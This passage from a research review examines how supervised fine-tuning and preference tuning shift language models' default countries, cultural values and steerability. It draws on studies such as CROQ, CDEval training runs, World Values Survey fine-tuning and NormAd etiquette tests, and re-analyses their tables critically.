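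The same reasoning applies to manners. If two answers to a question about a dinner invitation both recommend bringing wine, and annotators prefer the clearer one, their choice won't affect whether the model recommends wine in Riyadh. But in the Persian lunch scenario, one answer might accept the food at once and the other politely decline it, so the annotators' choice would teach the model a custom.

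### Leaving the country open

An opinion survey forces a model to take a position but doesn't reveal which country, if any, the model assumes. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied which countries models default to, using a dataset called CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). It contains 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages on 66 topics, from religion to commodity markets. A typical question asks which values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to be brief and to choose the place itself. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, lists up to five countries or regions that the answer refers to. This procedure was about 98% accurate in a manual check of 264 cases in four languages.

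The researchers first tested eight released assistants, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. About two-thirds of the time, the models chose a country where the language of the question is official, such as Greece for questions in Greek. Among the other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, while Gemini named both equally often. Even in English, the eight models together named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028).

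To find out when this preference arises, the researchers compared eight open models before and after alignment training, in English only. The table shows how many times each model named the two countries and how many different places it named in total.

| Model, base → instruct | United States | Japan | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 144 → 391 | 164 → 407 | 109 → 174 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 194 → 333 | 237 → 417 | 117 → 174 |
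| Gemma-2-9B | 317 → 217 | 124 → 269 | 95 → 136 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 202 → 285 | 100 → 250 | 80 → 154 |
| Mistral-7B | 146 → 580 | 98 → 233 | 91 → 160 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 385 → 304 | 98 → 321 | 147 → 150 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 399 → 247 | 183 → 489 | 142 → 118 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 606 → 386 | 180 → 343 | 144 → 127 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe this as convergence on the United States and Japan, but only the shift toward Japan is consistent. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. Qwen also turned toward China, which the 7B model named 32 times before alignment training and 310 times after it. Mentions of China fell in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment training moves every model toward American or Western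 culture.

Nobody has explained the preference for Japan. Perhaps the people or models that write example answers choose Japan as a culture that English-speaking readers will find both familiar and distinctive. The researchers suggest examining the instruction data. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) labels the cultural content of training data at several stages, but the counts in CROQ come only from models' answers.

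### Are the answers less diverse?

The last column of the table complicates another of the study's conclusions, that alignment training reduces cultural diversity. Six of the eight models named more places after alignment training than before. The researchers base their conclusion on a different measure, normalized entropy, which indicates how evenly a model spreads its mentions over the places it names:

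H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to place i, and n is the number of different places. H is 1 if the model names all of them equally often, and it approaches 0 as one place gets nearly all the mentions. On average, H fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The researchers write that it fell in every model, but their figures show it rising from 0.70 to 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B.

Dividing by log n also has a side effect. A model that starts to mention dozens of additional countries once or twice each gets a larger n, which can lower its score even though its answers have become more varied. Undoing the division gives a more intuitive number, the count of equally popular countries that would produce the same spread:

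effective number of countries = n^H

This number fell from 39 to 30 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39 to 24 for Mistral-7B, but it rose from 24 to 33 for Gemma-2-9B and from 29 to 40 for Gemma-2-27B. By this count, alignment training narrowed the range of countries that six of the eight models fell back on and widened it for both Gemma models.

### Where the shift happens in OLMo

Researchers can study SFT separately in the OLMo models because the developers publish the base, SFT and final versions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to four such sets of models. The two Olmo-3 sets share a base model, and the Think version is also trained to reason before answering.

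| Mentions, base → SFT → final | United States | Japan | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 97 → 520 → 566 | 64 → 130 → 163 | 109 → 252 → 53 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 216 → 390 → 368 | 61 → 361 → 221 | 155 → 33 → 44 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 186 → 212 → 171 | 35 → 395 → 478 | 608 → 85 → 41 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 186 → 213 → 289 | 35 → 453 → 386 | 608 → 88 → 200 |

The largest changes come between the base model and the SFT version, where OLMo-2-7B shifted overwhelmingly towards the United States and Olmo-3-7B towards Japan. The same organisation built both, so the country a model favours seems to depend on the training data. Similarly, the Alpaca and WildChat datasets had different effects on opinions about immigration.

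The Olmo-3 base model gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions, so the raw counts are misleading. It mentioned the United States 186 times, or 26 times per 100 usable answers. The rate fell to 17 after SFT and 13 in the final 7B version, so by this measure alignment training made Olmo-3-7B less focused on the United States. Mentions of Japan rose from 5 to 37 per 100 usable answers, an increase far too large to be explained by the base model's unusable answers.

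Later training sometimes reversed part of the SFT effect. In OLMo-2-32B, the training after SFT reduced mentions of Japan from 361 to 221 and raised the effective number of countries from 26 to 37, above the base model's 31. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe the later stages as smoothing out the effect of SFT without correcting it. That description fits most of their results but is too pessimistic for this model.

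### Different prompts for different stages

Base models often don't answer a plain question, so the researchers gave them a prompt that begins with four solved examples. Two are ordinary quiz questions, and two are questions about religion in which the answer begins by choosing a country. The instruct models received only the question and the instruction to choose a place.

This matters because the prompt changes at the same step where the answers change most. Each example uses a different country, which may encourage a base model to vary its choice. The scoring could also affect the comparison. If a base model's answer repeated a country from the examples, the researchers counted it as no answer, to avoid crediting the model with a choice the prompt had made. This would undercount any example country that the model already favoured, while instruct models couldn't lose mentions in this way.

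As a check, the researchers gave the final versions of OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3-7B the same prompt as the base models. The United States and Japan remained prominent, so the prompt doesn't account for the whole shift. But the answers of the two smaller models depended more on the prompt than those of the 32B model. The check also covered only the final versions, so it is stronger evidence that something changed between the base model and the released assistant than of the exact size of the change at SFT.

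Alignment training may also make a model give its most likely answer more often without changing how it ranks the possible answers. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of naming the United States and a smaller chance of naming any other country. If training makes it give its most likely answer most of the time, the United States will dominate the answers even though the countries' order hasn't changed. This could explain the result for OLMo-2-7B, whose base model already named the United States most often, but it can't explain the result for Olmo-3-7B, whose base model named the United States five times as often as Japan and whose SFT version named Japan nearly twice as often as the United States.

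Another limitation is that the comparison between stages used only English. The released assistants usually chose a country where people speak the language of the question, so an increase in mentions of the United States may partly mean that models have learned to match the country to the language. If so, the same training might move answers in Spanish toward Mexico and answers in Hindi toward India. The increase in mentions of Japan is better evidence that training created a preference, since English isn't an official language there.

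### SFT or preference tuning?

Three of these studies suggest that SFT has the larger effect for English dialects, political positions and the choice of country. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that its influence may also last. They used SFT to give Llama-3.1-8B a strong preference for one party's answers, then continued training on a balanced set of examples. A second round of SFT removed the preference, but DPO on the same examples left it almost intact. DPO removed it only when a clear majority of the examples favored the other party. A developer who discovers after SFT that a model always assumes American manners might find that a balanced set of preference pairs isn't enough to change this.

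SFT doesn't cause every such change, however. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options over harmful ones is absent after SFT and first appears at DPO, according to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026).

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and chat models on disputes between countries. In six pairs, the chat model favoured its developer's country or region more than the base model did. The shift was largest in Qwen 2.5, which went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six out of seven could still be chance (p = 0.125), and the researchers can't tell which stage of alignment training was responsible, or whether it created the bias or only made an existing one measurable.

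Qwen's shift toward China in that test agrees with its increased mentions of China in CROQ. But Ryan and colleagues found no corresponding shift toward Chinese opinion in the older Qwen1.5. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different versions of Qwen and concern three separate things: whose side the model takes, which country it uses as an example, and whose survey answers it matches. A model could side with China in a border dispute, describe a Japanese tea ceremony when asked about a tradition, and match American opinions about alcohol.

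### From assumed countries to manners

Only one of CROQ's 66 topics is manners and etiquette, with 20 of the 1,320 questions. Even there, the researchers counted the countries named and didn't check the advice. An answer about table manners that describes Japanese customs counts as a mention of Japan, whether or not the description is correct.

Users also rarely tell a model to choose a place. Someone who asks whether to open a present at once, without naming a country, probably wants an answer that works where they live. In the 90-society study, the default ratings of the four recent models were closest to the models' own ratings for the United States or Australia, not Japan. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast suggests that the country a model picks when told to choose can differ from the country whose norms it applies by default.

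Researchers would need such default ratings from the base, SFT and final versions of one model to show that alignment training changes the second kind of default.

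## Training toward one culture, and what the training data contain

Developers train assistants on many datasets at once, so comparing successive versions of a model can show that its default changed, but rarely which data caused the change. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided this problem by training models on one cultural preference at a time. They measured how quickly the preference became the default and whether the model could still express the opposite view when prompted to.

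### One side of a cultural dimension

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures on six dimensions. Each dimension has two poles. For power distance, the poles are accepting hierarchy and treating people as equals. Every question offers two actions, one for each pole. For instance, someone who disagrees with a team leader can defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them.

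Most of these questions are about values, not etiquette. They don't ask what is acceptable in a particular country, and the prompt tells the model not to assume a nationality. This suits the experiment because a model doesn't need to know any country's customs to answer as instructed.

Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, which made twelve runs per setup. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini is a released assistant, so they were adding training to a finished product. Each run used roughly 220 to 250 questions. The test questions were all new to the models and included every question about work and family, two topics the researchers had left out of training.

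### Testing whether a model still follows instructions

Steerability is how far a model's answers shift toward another perspective when the prompt asks for it. To test steerability, the researchers put a principle such as treating people as equals in the prompt and told the model to follow it even against its own preference. The model then had to choose between two answers, A and B.

The researchers recorded the probability of each letter as the model's next word. Models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked again with the answers swapped and averaged the results. They then repeated this with the opposite principle. A question counts as steerable only if the requested answer has the higher average probability under both principles. The following invented numbers show how a model could fail.

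| Principle in the prompt | Requested answer | Probability when listed as A | Probability when listed as B | Average | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect hierarchy | Defer to the leader | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Treat people as equals | Defend your view | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |

This model follows one instruction but not the other, so the question isn't steerable. A model that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the questions, and one that always gave the same answer to a question, whatever the principle, would pass none.

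The default test uses the same questions without a principle. The score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the answer it was trained toward. The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models reply in their own words. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated these replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the given pole.

### The default changes first

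SFT shifted Llama-3.1's default to the trained side on nearly all questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, on average across the twelve runs.

| Llama-3.1 | Before training | After 48 updates | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions | 88% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Written answers with no principle given (7 = trained pole) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Written answers when asked for the opposite pole (7 = opposite pole) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

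Each update used a single question, so fewer than 50 examples removed most of the steerability measured by multiple choice. By the end, the model gave the trained answer whatever the prompt asked for. The results were nearly the same on work and family, so the model had learned a general preference, not just answers to particular questions.

In written answers, however, the model could still express the opposite pole when asked. These answers became weaker but stayed above the neutral score of 4, so the model that always chose "defer to the leader" could still argue, on the whole, for speaking up. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers also stayed highly steerable until the last two checkpoints.

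The multiple-choice result may therefore partly reflect a habit of ignoring everything in a multiple-choice prompt except the two options. A model could learn this habit in training because every training prompt offered a choice between two actions, the right answer was always on the same side, and no prompt contained a principle to follow.

### How DPO and RLHF differ from SFT

DPO and RLHF both have a setting, β, that determines how strongly training can pull the model away from its starting point. In the ideal case, if one answer's reward is higher than the other's, then

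new odds = starting odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose the starting odds between two answers are even and the reward gap is 0.3. With β = 5, the model chooses the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. With β = 50, the odds in favor of that answer are more than three million to one, so a modest preference in the reward model can become a near certainty in the language model.

In the DPO runs, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β. Steerability depended much more on β, staying above 80% at β = 0.5 but falling below 25% at β = 20. At β = 0.5, the model therefore had a one-sided default but could still follow the opposite principle on most questions. The equivalent for etiquette would be a model that gives American advice by default but adapts when the user names a country.

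In the RLHF runs, the model's final default answer was on the trained side for 52% of questions at β = 5 and 92% at β = 1,000. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and faster at higher values. Written answers also became less steerable during training, but the models with the weakest settings ended up the least steerable.

The RLHF figures are also less reliable than the SFT ones. At β = 10, the models assigned the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so the test compared two answers they would rarely have given. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences can't be distinguished from chance. DPO and RLHF can't be ranked because the researchers used them on different models and their β values aren't on a common scale.

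### When annotators disagree

In some of the RLHF runs, the researchers simulated disagreement by flipping the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the questions used to train the reward model.

| Share of labels flipped | Default on the trained side, β = 5 | Default on the trained side, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 47% | 70% |

Strong training produced almost the same default when a quarter of the labels were flipped as when none were, because the reward models had generalized from the majority of the labels. On new questions about familiar topics, they gave the majority's side the higher score at least 90% of the time.

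With 45% flipped, the reward models gave the two sides almost equal scores and scored the majority's side higher on only about two-thirds of new questions. A high β turned even these small differences into firm choices, which explains why the default ended up near 70%.

Real disagreement among annotators is more complicated than it was here, where each question had a single label and the flips were random. If a quarter of the annotators came from Malaysia and the rest from the United States, the two groups would disagree about opening gifts but agree about thanking the host. A reward model could learn which questions they disagree on, but if the data didn't identify the annotators' countries, it couldn't learn which users should get which answer.

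### Losing a view or losing access to it

A model that doesn't follow a principle may be unable to identify which answer matches it, or it may identify that answer and still pick the other. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 which of the two answers better expressed a given principle, regardless of which it would pick. It was right for both poles on 76% of questions before SFT and on 11% afterwards. They conclude that most of the loss in steerability is accompanied by a failure to recognize the right answer.

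Following a principle and recognizing both answers are less closely connected than this suggests. Before training, the model followed both principles on 88% of the questions but recognized both answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% it did what was asked despite failing the recognition test. A second experiment used American survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Training toward one group made the model worse at following instructions, with steerability falling from 46% to 31%, but raised recognition from 13% to 33%.

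In the repair experiment, the researchers took the fully trained Llama-3.1 models and trained them further on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from almost zero to 95%, while the models' default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of the questions. Written answers became slightly more steerable than they were originally. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts probably helped. Still, a few hundred questions about other topics are unlikely to have taught the models from scratch what deferring to authority means at work or at home. More likely, the earlier training had left that knowledge in place but made the models stop using it.

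These results are better evidence of what alignment training can do than of what it usually does. Recent assistants still apply NormAd's written rules almost as well as people do, presumably because their training, unlike the training in this experiment, included many prompts for which following instructions was rewarded. Ordinary training may still weaken this ability somewhat. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

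### Choosing a mixture of defaults

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from collapsing. A developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from that mixture. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective s with probability p(s), and the developer's target is q(s), the ideal result is proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

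where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would produce odds of 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, then α = ½ gives odds of about 10 to 1. In two preliminary tests, the models moved closer to their targets, but the researchers didn't check whether they also remained steerable.

A mixture of answers makes sense for opinions but could make advice about etiquette unpredictable. Someone in Kuala Lumpur who asks about opening a present at a party doesn't benefit if half of all users get the Malaysian answer. The model would be more useful if it explained that customs differ or asked where the party is.

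### Training on fourteen countries at once

Training a model on many cultures, a natural remedy for one-sided training, can also make its answers more uniform. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, used SFT to train six small instruct models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Jordan and the United States. Each prompt described a person by country, region, age, sex, social class, education and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person had. The 31 questions covered subjects such as trust, religion and politics, so the study concerns values and opinions, not etiquette.

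The researchers then tested the models on the same questions with 80 other people per country. They compared any two answers with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

For questions whose options have no natural order, similarity is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

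Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma-2) and 11.9 points (Mistral). Diversity fell sharply.

| Diversity score | Before training | All 14 countries | Without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
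| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The corresponding score for the real respondents was 37.9. After training, the models also chose the most common human answer more often than before, and most chose it more often than people do. The typical model used only one or two options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

Leaving out the American and Australian answers didn't prevent the collapse, so the collapse can happen without a pull toward American views. A model can give everyone the same answer because that answer is the most common in the training data, wherever the people who gave it live.

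### Why alignment can rise as diversity falls

Part of this trade-off comes from the measures themselves. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and the prompt contains no information about who gives which answer.

| | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Model that says yes for a random 60% of people | 52 | 48 |
| Model that always says yes | 60 | 0 |

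The second model gains eight points of alignment and loses all its diversity, although it has neither gained nor lost information about either country. The real people would also score 48 for diversity, even though the two countries don't differ at all. The diversity score compares individuals, so it mixes disagreement within countries with differences between them.

Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer, which makes this worse. A model that had learned the 60–40 split perfectly would answer yes every time, and its diversity would be zero.

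This doesn't explain everything, because Gemma-2, with a score of 0.5, gave nearly identical answers for Nigerians and New Zealanders, whose views on religion surely differ on average. But the human score of 37.9 is the wrong target for a model meant to represent countries. A better test would compare each country's average answers, as Eriksson and colleagues did when they measured compression in everyday norms across 90 societies.

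Zhang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes choose a cautious middle option because it is close to many people's answers, but their example doesn't fit this explanation. When asked whether they trust people of another nationality, just under 54% of people said they trust them somewhat, while nearly all the trained models always answered "do not trust very much". When more than half of people choose one option on an ordered scale, that option has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. The models would therefore have scored higher on the researchers' own measure with "trust somewhat", so something else must have gone wrong.

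The researchers also warn that fine-tuning can harm minorities, citing the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst. Qwen2.5's alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. But after training on all 14 countries, alignment with the group rose in three of the six models. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models by recording which artificial neurons were most active on the survey questions. After training, most models reused less than 10% of the neurons they had relied on before, and they used fewer overall. The researchers think the training compressed cultural information too much, but they don't claim to have shown that this caused the uniform answers.

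### How much culture the training data contain

If ordinary alignment data rarely mention manners, a model has few chances to learn how to adapt them to different cultures. *The Culture Funnel*, a study from Cohere Labs, labeled 5.6 million items from ten datasets to measure how much cultural content each stage of training contains.

They had Cohere's model Command A assign each item to one category. The cultural categories are knowledge (such as facts about holidays), preference (shared attitudes), dynamics (how people behave in a situation), bias (stereotypes) and a general category for incidental references. A question about a suitable gift for an Egyptian wedding counts as dynamics, the category where most everyday norms belong. For the later stages, they gave the model only the users' prompts, not the answers.

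| Dataset | Use | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, with prompts by a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, with international volunteers | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with assistants | 24% |

The researchers describe a steady decline in cultural content from pretraining to SFT to preference tuning, but their overall figures show more of it in UltraFeedback, the preference data, than in Dolci, the SFT data. This is mainly because 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts are mathematics. Without those prompts, the cultural share is 18% in Dolci and 19% in UltraFeedback, so there is little sign of a decline between these two stages.

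The drop from 65% to 12% is also hard to interpret. CulturaX items are whole documents, and a long web page is more likely to mention a place or a holiday than a one-line prompt is. The researchers also sampled 100,000 documents in English but at most 10,000 in each other language, so English made up only about 12% of the sample, far less than in the training data for most English-speaking assistants.

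Real conversations make a fairer comparison because Command A labeled what users wrote there too. About 24% of the ShareLM items were cultural, twice the share in Dolci, so by this measure SFT data underrepresent how often people bring up culture. Aya and PRISM show that developers could get far more cultural prompts by asking people around the world to write them.

Even 12% overstates how much of the data is about norms. Translating a passage from Russian to Korean and adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees both count as general culture. Knowledge and general culture were the largest categories in every dataset. The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Command A's agreement with the majority of human annotators on the cultural category was only 0.27 for English. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.32.

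### Which countries the data mention

The labels also record which country each item is about. In the English part of CulturaX, 18% of the cultural documents with a location were about the United States, followed by India with 8% and the United Kingdom with 4%. A model that learned mostly from such text could default to American norms even before alignment training.

Across all languages, India was the most frequent location in both CulturaX and Dolci, the SFT data for Olmo 3. Yet in the CROQ comparison, Olmo 3 7B turned sharply toward Japan during SFT, so it didn't simply adopt the country that appeared most often in its training prompts. Its preference could still come from the answers, which Command A didn't label, or from the way the examples present Japan.

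### Adding labels to the training data

The researchers at Cohere Labs also tested whether the labels could improve a model. They first further trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual assistant with about three billion parameters, on only the cultural part of a translated version of Dolci. Its NormAd score barely changed, from 70.8% to 71.0%, and its score on a mathematics test fell by five points. This suggests that selecting every item that mentions culture isn't a good way to teach a model etiquette.

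In a second test, the researchers trained the base model on the full dataset, either with or without the labels. The labels gave the topic, task, kind of culture, country and language. They appeared at the end of the prompt and again before the answer, but the researchers randomly left many of them out of the prompts so that the model would learn to supply them itself. When asked about a gift in Korea, a model trained this way may write the label "Korea" before answering.

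With the labels, the NormAd score rose from 65.4% to 73.4%, while the score on BLEnD, a test of everyday facts about different cultures, fell by one point. The model showed no sign of having learned more about other countries, so it probably made better use of what it already knew or of what the prompt contained. This fits the repair experiment, in which training Llama-3.1 to recognize a principle restored its ability to follow it.

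The comparison adds all the labels at once, so it can't show whether the cultural ones were responsible. Writing a few words about the question before answering might help even if those words were about something other than culture. The researchers report one run of each version.

Developers can also train a model specifically to follow cultural norms. The taarof experiment did this with DPO, and *CultureRL* (2026), a paper presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, does it with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues list *CultureRL* among a growing number of methods for cultural alignment, but object that developers judge such methods mainly by how closely a model's answers match human labels. A model could do well by that standard while treating neighbouring countries alike. Pairs of questions that people in two countries answer in opposite ways would reveal this.

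### Creating a preference or amplifying one

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) offers a rival explanation for the uniformity of trained models. In its test on metaphors, fine-tuning exposed and amplified preferences the base model already had. If the same is true of manners, alignment training may only reveal an American default that came from pretraining.

The formula for RLHF shows how this could happen. Training multiplies the model's starting odds, so if two answers earn equal rewards, the model keeps its original preference between them. Some of the weakest RLHF runs look like this. At β = 10, Llama-3.1 ended up on the side it originally favoured in four of the six dimensions, whichever side the researchers rewarded. But these models had become poor at answering in the required format, so they are weak evidence.

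Strong training can reverse a model's preference as well as amplify it. With only a few hundred examples, SFT moved the default to the trained side in all twelve Llama-3.1 runs, including those in which the model had started by favouring the other side. Both answers were already available to the model, so this doesn't show that training can create a view from nothing.

Annotators rarely choose between two answers because of a metaphor, and metaphors, unlike norms, aren't right in one country and wrong in another. The result on metaphors therefore applies to norms mainly where the training data contain little about them. Where ordinary preference data rarely involve etiquette, the default from pretraining would persist or grow stronger. But a dataset that repeatedly rewards one custom can replace that default, as the taarof training did.

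## Model size and stated context

Further training can destroy or restore a model's ability to follow stated context. Developers might also hope to improve this ability by building larger models. The best available test of whether size helps is to compare models of different sizes within one family, which a single developer trained in much the same way. Comparisons between families or generations mix the effect of size with the effects of everything else that changed.

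### The Llama models in NormAd

Rao and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and three sizes of Llama 1. They conclude that accuracy rises with size when the prompt states the rule. Their appendix gives each model's recall. This is the share of stories it judged correctly, calculated separately for stories whose correct answer is "yes", "no" or "neutral" and then averaged. Random guessing would score 33%.

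| Llama 2 Chat, recall (%) | No context | Country | Value plus country | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 46 | 47 | 42 | 45 |
| 13B | 50 | 52 | 36 | 69 |
| 70B | 52 | 34 | 49 | 69 |

The difference between the last column and the first is how much the model gained from reading the rule. The 7B model gained nothing, the 13B model gained 19 points and the 70B model gained 17. Size made a large difference between 7B and 13B but no visible difference between 13B and 70B, a more than fivefold increase. A model probably needs to be good enough at reading instructions to apply a one-sentence rule to a five-sentence story, and beyond that point more parameters may add little.

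When the prompt named only the country, the 70B model did worst, at 34%. Rao and colleagues noticed this drop and a similar one in the 30B version of Llama 1. They suggest that a country's name may not have been enough context to draw out the right cultural answers.

### One answer to almost every story

The appendix also gives precision, which for each answer is the share of the times the model gave it that it was right, and F1, which combines precision and recall. Together these three figures can reveal a model that gives the same answer to everything. If that answer is correct for a share s of the stories, the averages over the three possible answers are

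precision = s / 3

recall = 1 / 3

F1 = 2s / (3 + 3s)

The number of stories of each kind gives the value of s.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Always "no" | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always "neither" | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Llama 1 30B (SFT), country only | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, country only | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The Llama 1 model got exactly the scores it would get by answering "neither" every time. Llama 2 Chat 70B must also have given the same answer to nearly all the stories, probably "no" or "neither". Its higher precision means only that it was right more than half the time on the few stories where it answered something else.

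Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 52% when the prompt contained no cultural context and 18 points lower when the prompt named a country. A lack of context doesn't explain the lower score well, because the model did better with less information. Something about the country prompt must have changed how it answered.

The wording of that prompt may be responsible. It instructs the model to make no extra inferences outside the given context and country, and to align only to the country given. A model that followed this literally could answer "neither" because the word "Egypt" doesn't settle whether Michael should have emptied his plate. The shortage of context would then matter only because of the instruction. A smaller model that followed the instruction less closely would avoid the problem and score higher. Running the same stories without the instruction would test this explanation.

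The 30B version of Llama 1 needs a different explanation, because it also answered "neither" to everything when it had no context.

### Size or tuning?

Contextual AI, which released these Llama 1 models, trained several versions of each size. All went through SFT, and some then went through preference tuning with PPO, DPO or KTO. Comparing the versions can show how much the effect of size depends on the tuning.

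| Llama 1, recall (%) | Country, 13B | Country, 30B | Rule, 13B | Rule, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37 | 33 | 34 | 39 |
| SFT and PPO | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| SFT and DPO | 33 | 45 | 33 | 57 |
| SFT and KTO | 34 | 49 | 33 | 63 |

When the prompt included the rule, going from 13B to 30B raised recall by 30 points for the KTO models and 5 points for the models with SFT alone, but did not raise it for the PPO models. Given only the country, the 30B KTO model scored 49%, which is better than chance. The 30B SFT model's failure at the same task therefore reflects how Contextual AI tuned it rather than a limit of models that size.

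Most of the 13B models scored at or near 33% in every condition, so the comparison may mainly show which models had learned to use three answer options. If a model can't use them, its score doesn't measure its knowledge of etiquette. The appendix may also contain errors. It lists the 30B KTO model at only 35% when given the value and country, but the main text counts this model among the best in that condition.

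Scores varied more among 7B models than between the sizes of Llama 2 Chat. With the rule in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat scored 45% at 7B, OLMo-7B scored 75% after SFT, and Mistral-7B scored 81%. That is a range of 36 points, compared with 24 points between Llama 2 Chat at 7B and at 70B. Mistral-7B and the SFT version of OLMo-7B both beat the 70B model, though they have a tenth of its parameters. Preference tuning did not always help, since OLMo-7B fell from 75% to 64% after DPO.

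More explicit context did not always help either. GPT-3.5 scored 60% with the value and country but only 41% with the rule itself, and Llama 2 Chat 13B did worse with the value and country than with the country alone. A developer who wanted one of these older models to follow a stated norm would have gained more by choosing the right model family and checking the prompt than by using a larger model.

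### Telling a model where the user lives

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to introduce what they call the explicit–implicit localization gap. The model has the local information but doesn't use it when the language of the question is the only clue.

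The gap was measured with nearly 12,000 questions about Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. Each question has two possible answers, one of which is usually American. One asks whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". In the explicit version, the question is in English and begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, it is in Turkish and names no country.

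gap = share right (English, country stated) − share right (local language, no country)

The gap narrowed with size in both families where they compared two sizes of instruct model.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 35 points (9B) | 22 points (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 37 points (8B) | 20 points (70B) |

The gap between questions that state the country and questions that leave it out probably narrowed because the larger models had become better at inferring the country from the language. Better use of stated context would have widened the gap by improving results on the questions that state the country. The gap can narrow only if a model improves more on the questions that leave the country out or gets worse on those that state it, and the second is unlikely.

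The smaller models also had little room to improve when the prompt stated the country. In a later experiment with the same kinds of question, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 86–91% of the time, depending on the country, when the prompt stated it, so even a perfect larger model could score at most about 14 points higher. Without a stated country, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 55–62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

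The test makes stated context look especially powerful because many of the questions are easy once the prompt gives the user's country. One question is whether the user is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul. If the prompt includes "I live in Turkey", the only other fact needed is that Istanbul is in Turkey. The following figures are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions about | No country stated | Country stated |
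|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 91% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 79% |
| Cultural facts and customs (CulturalBench) | 75% | 86% |

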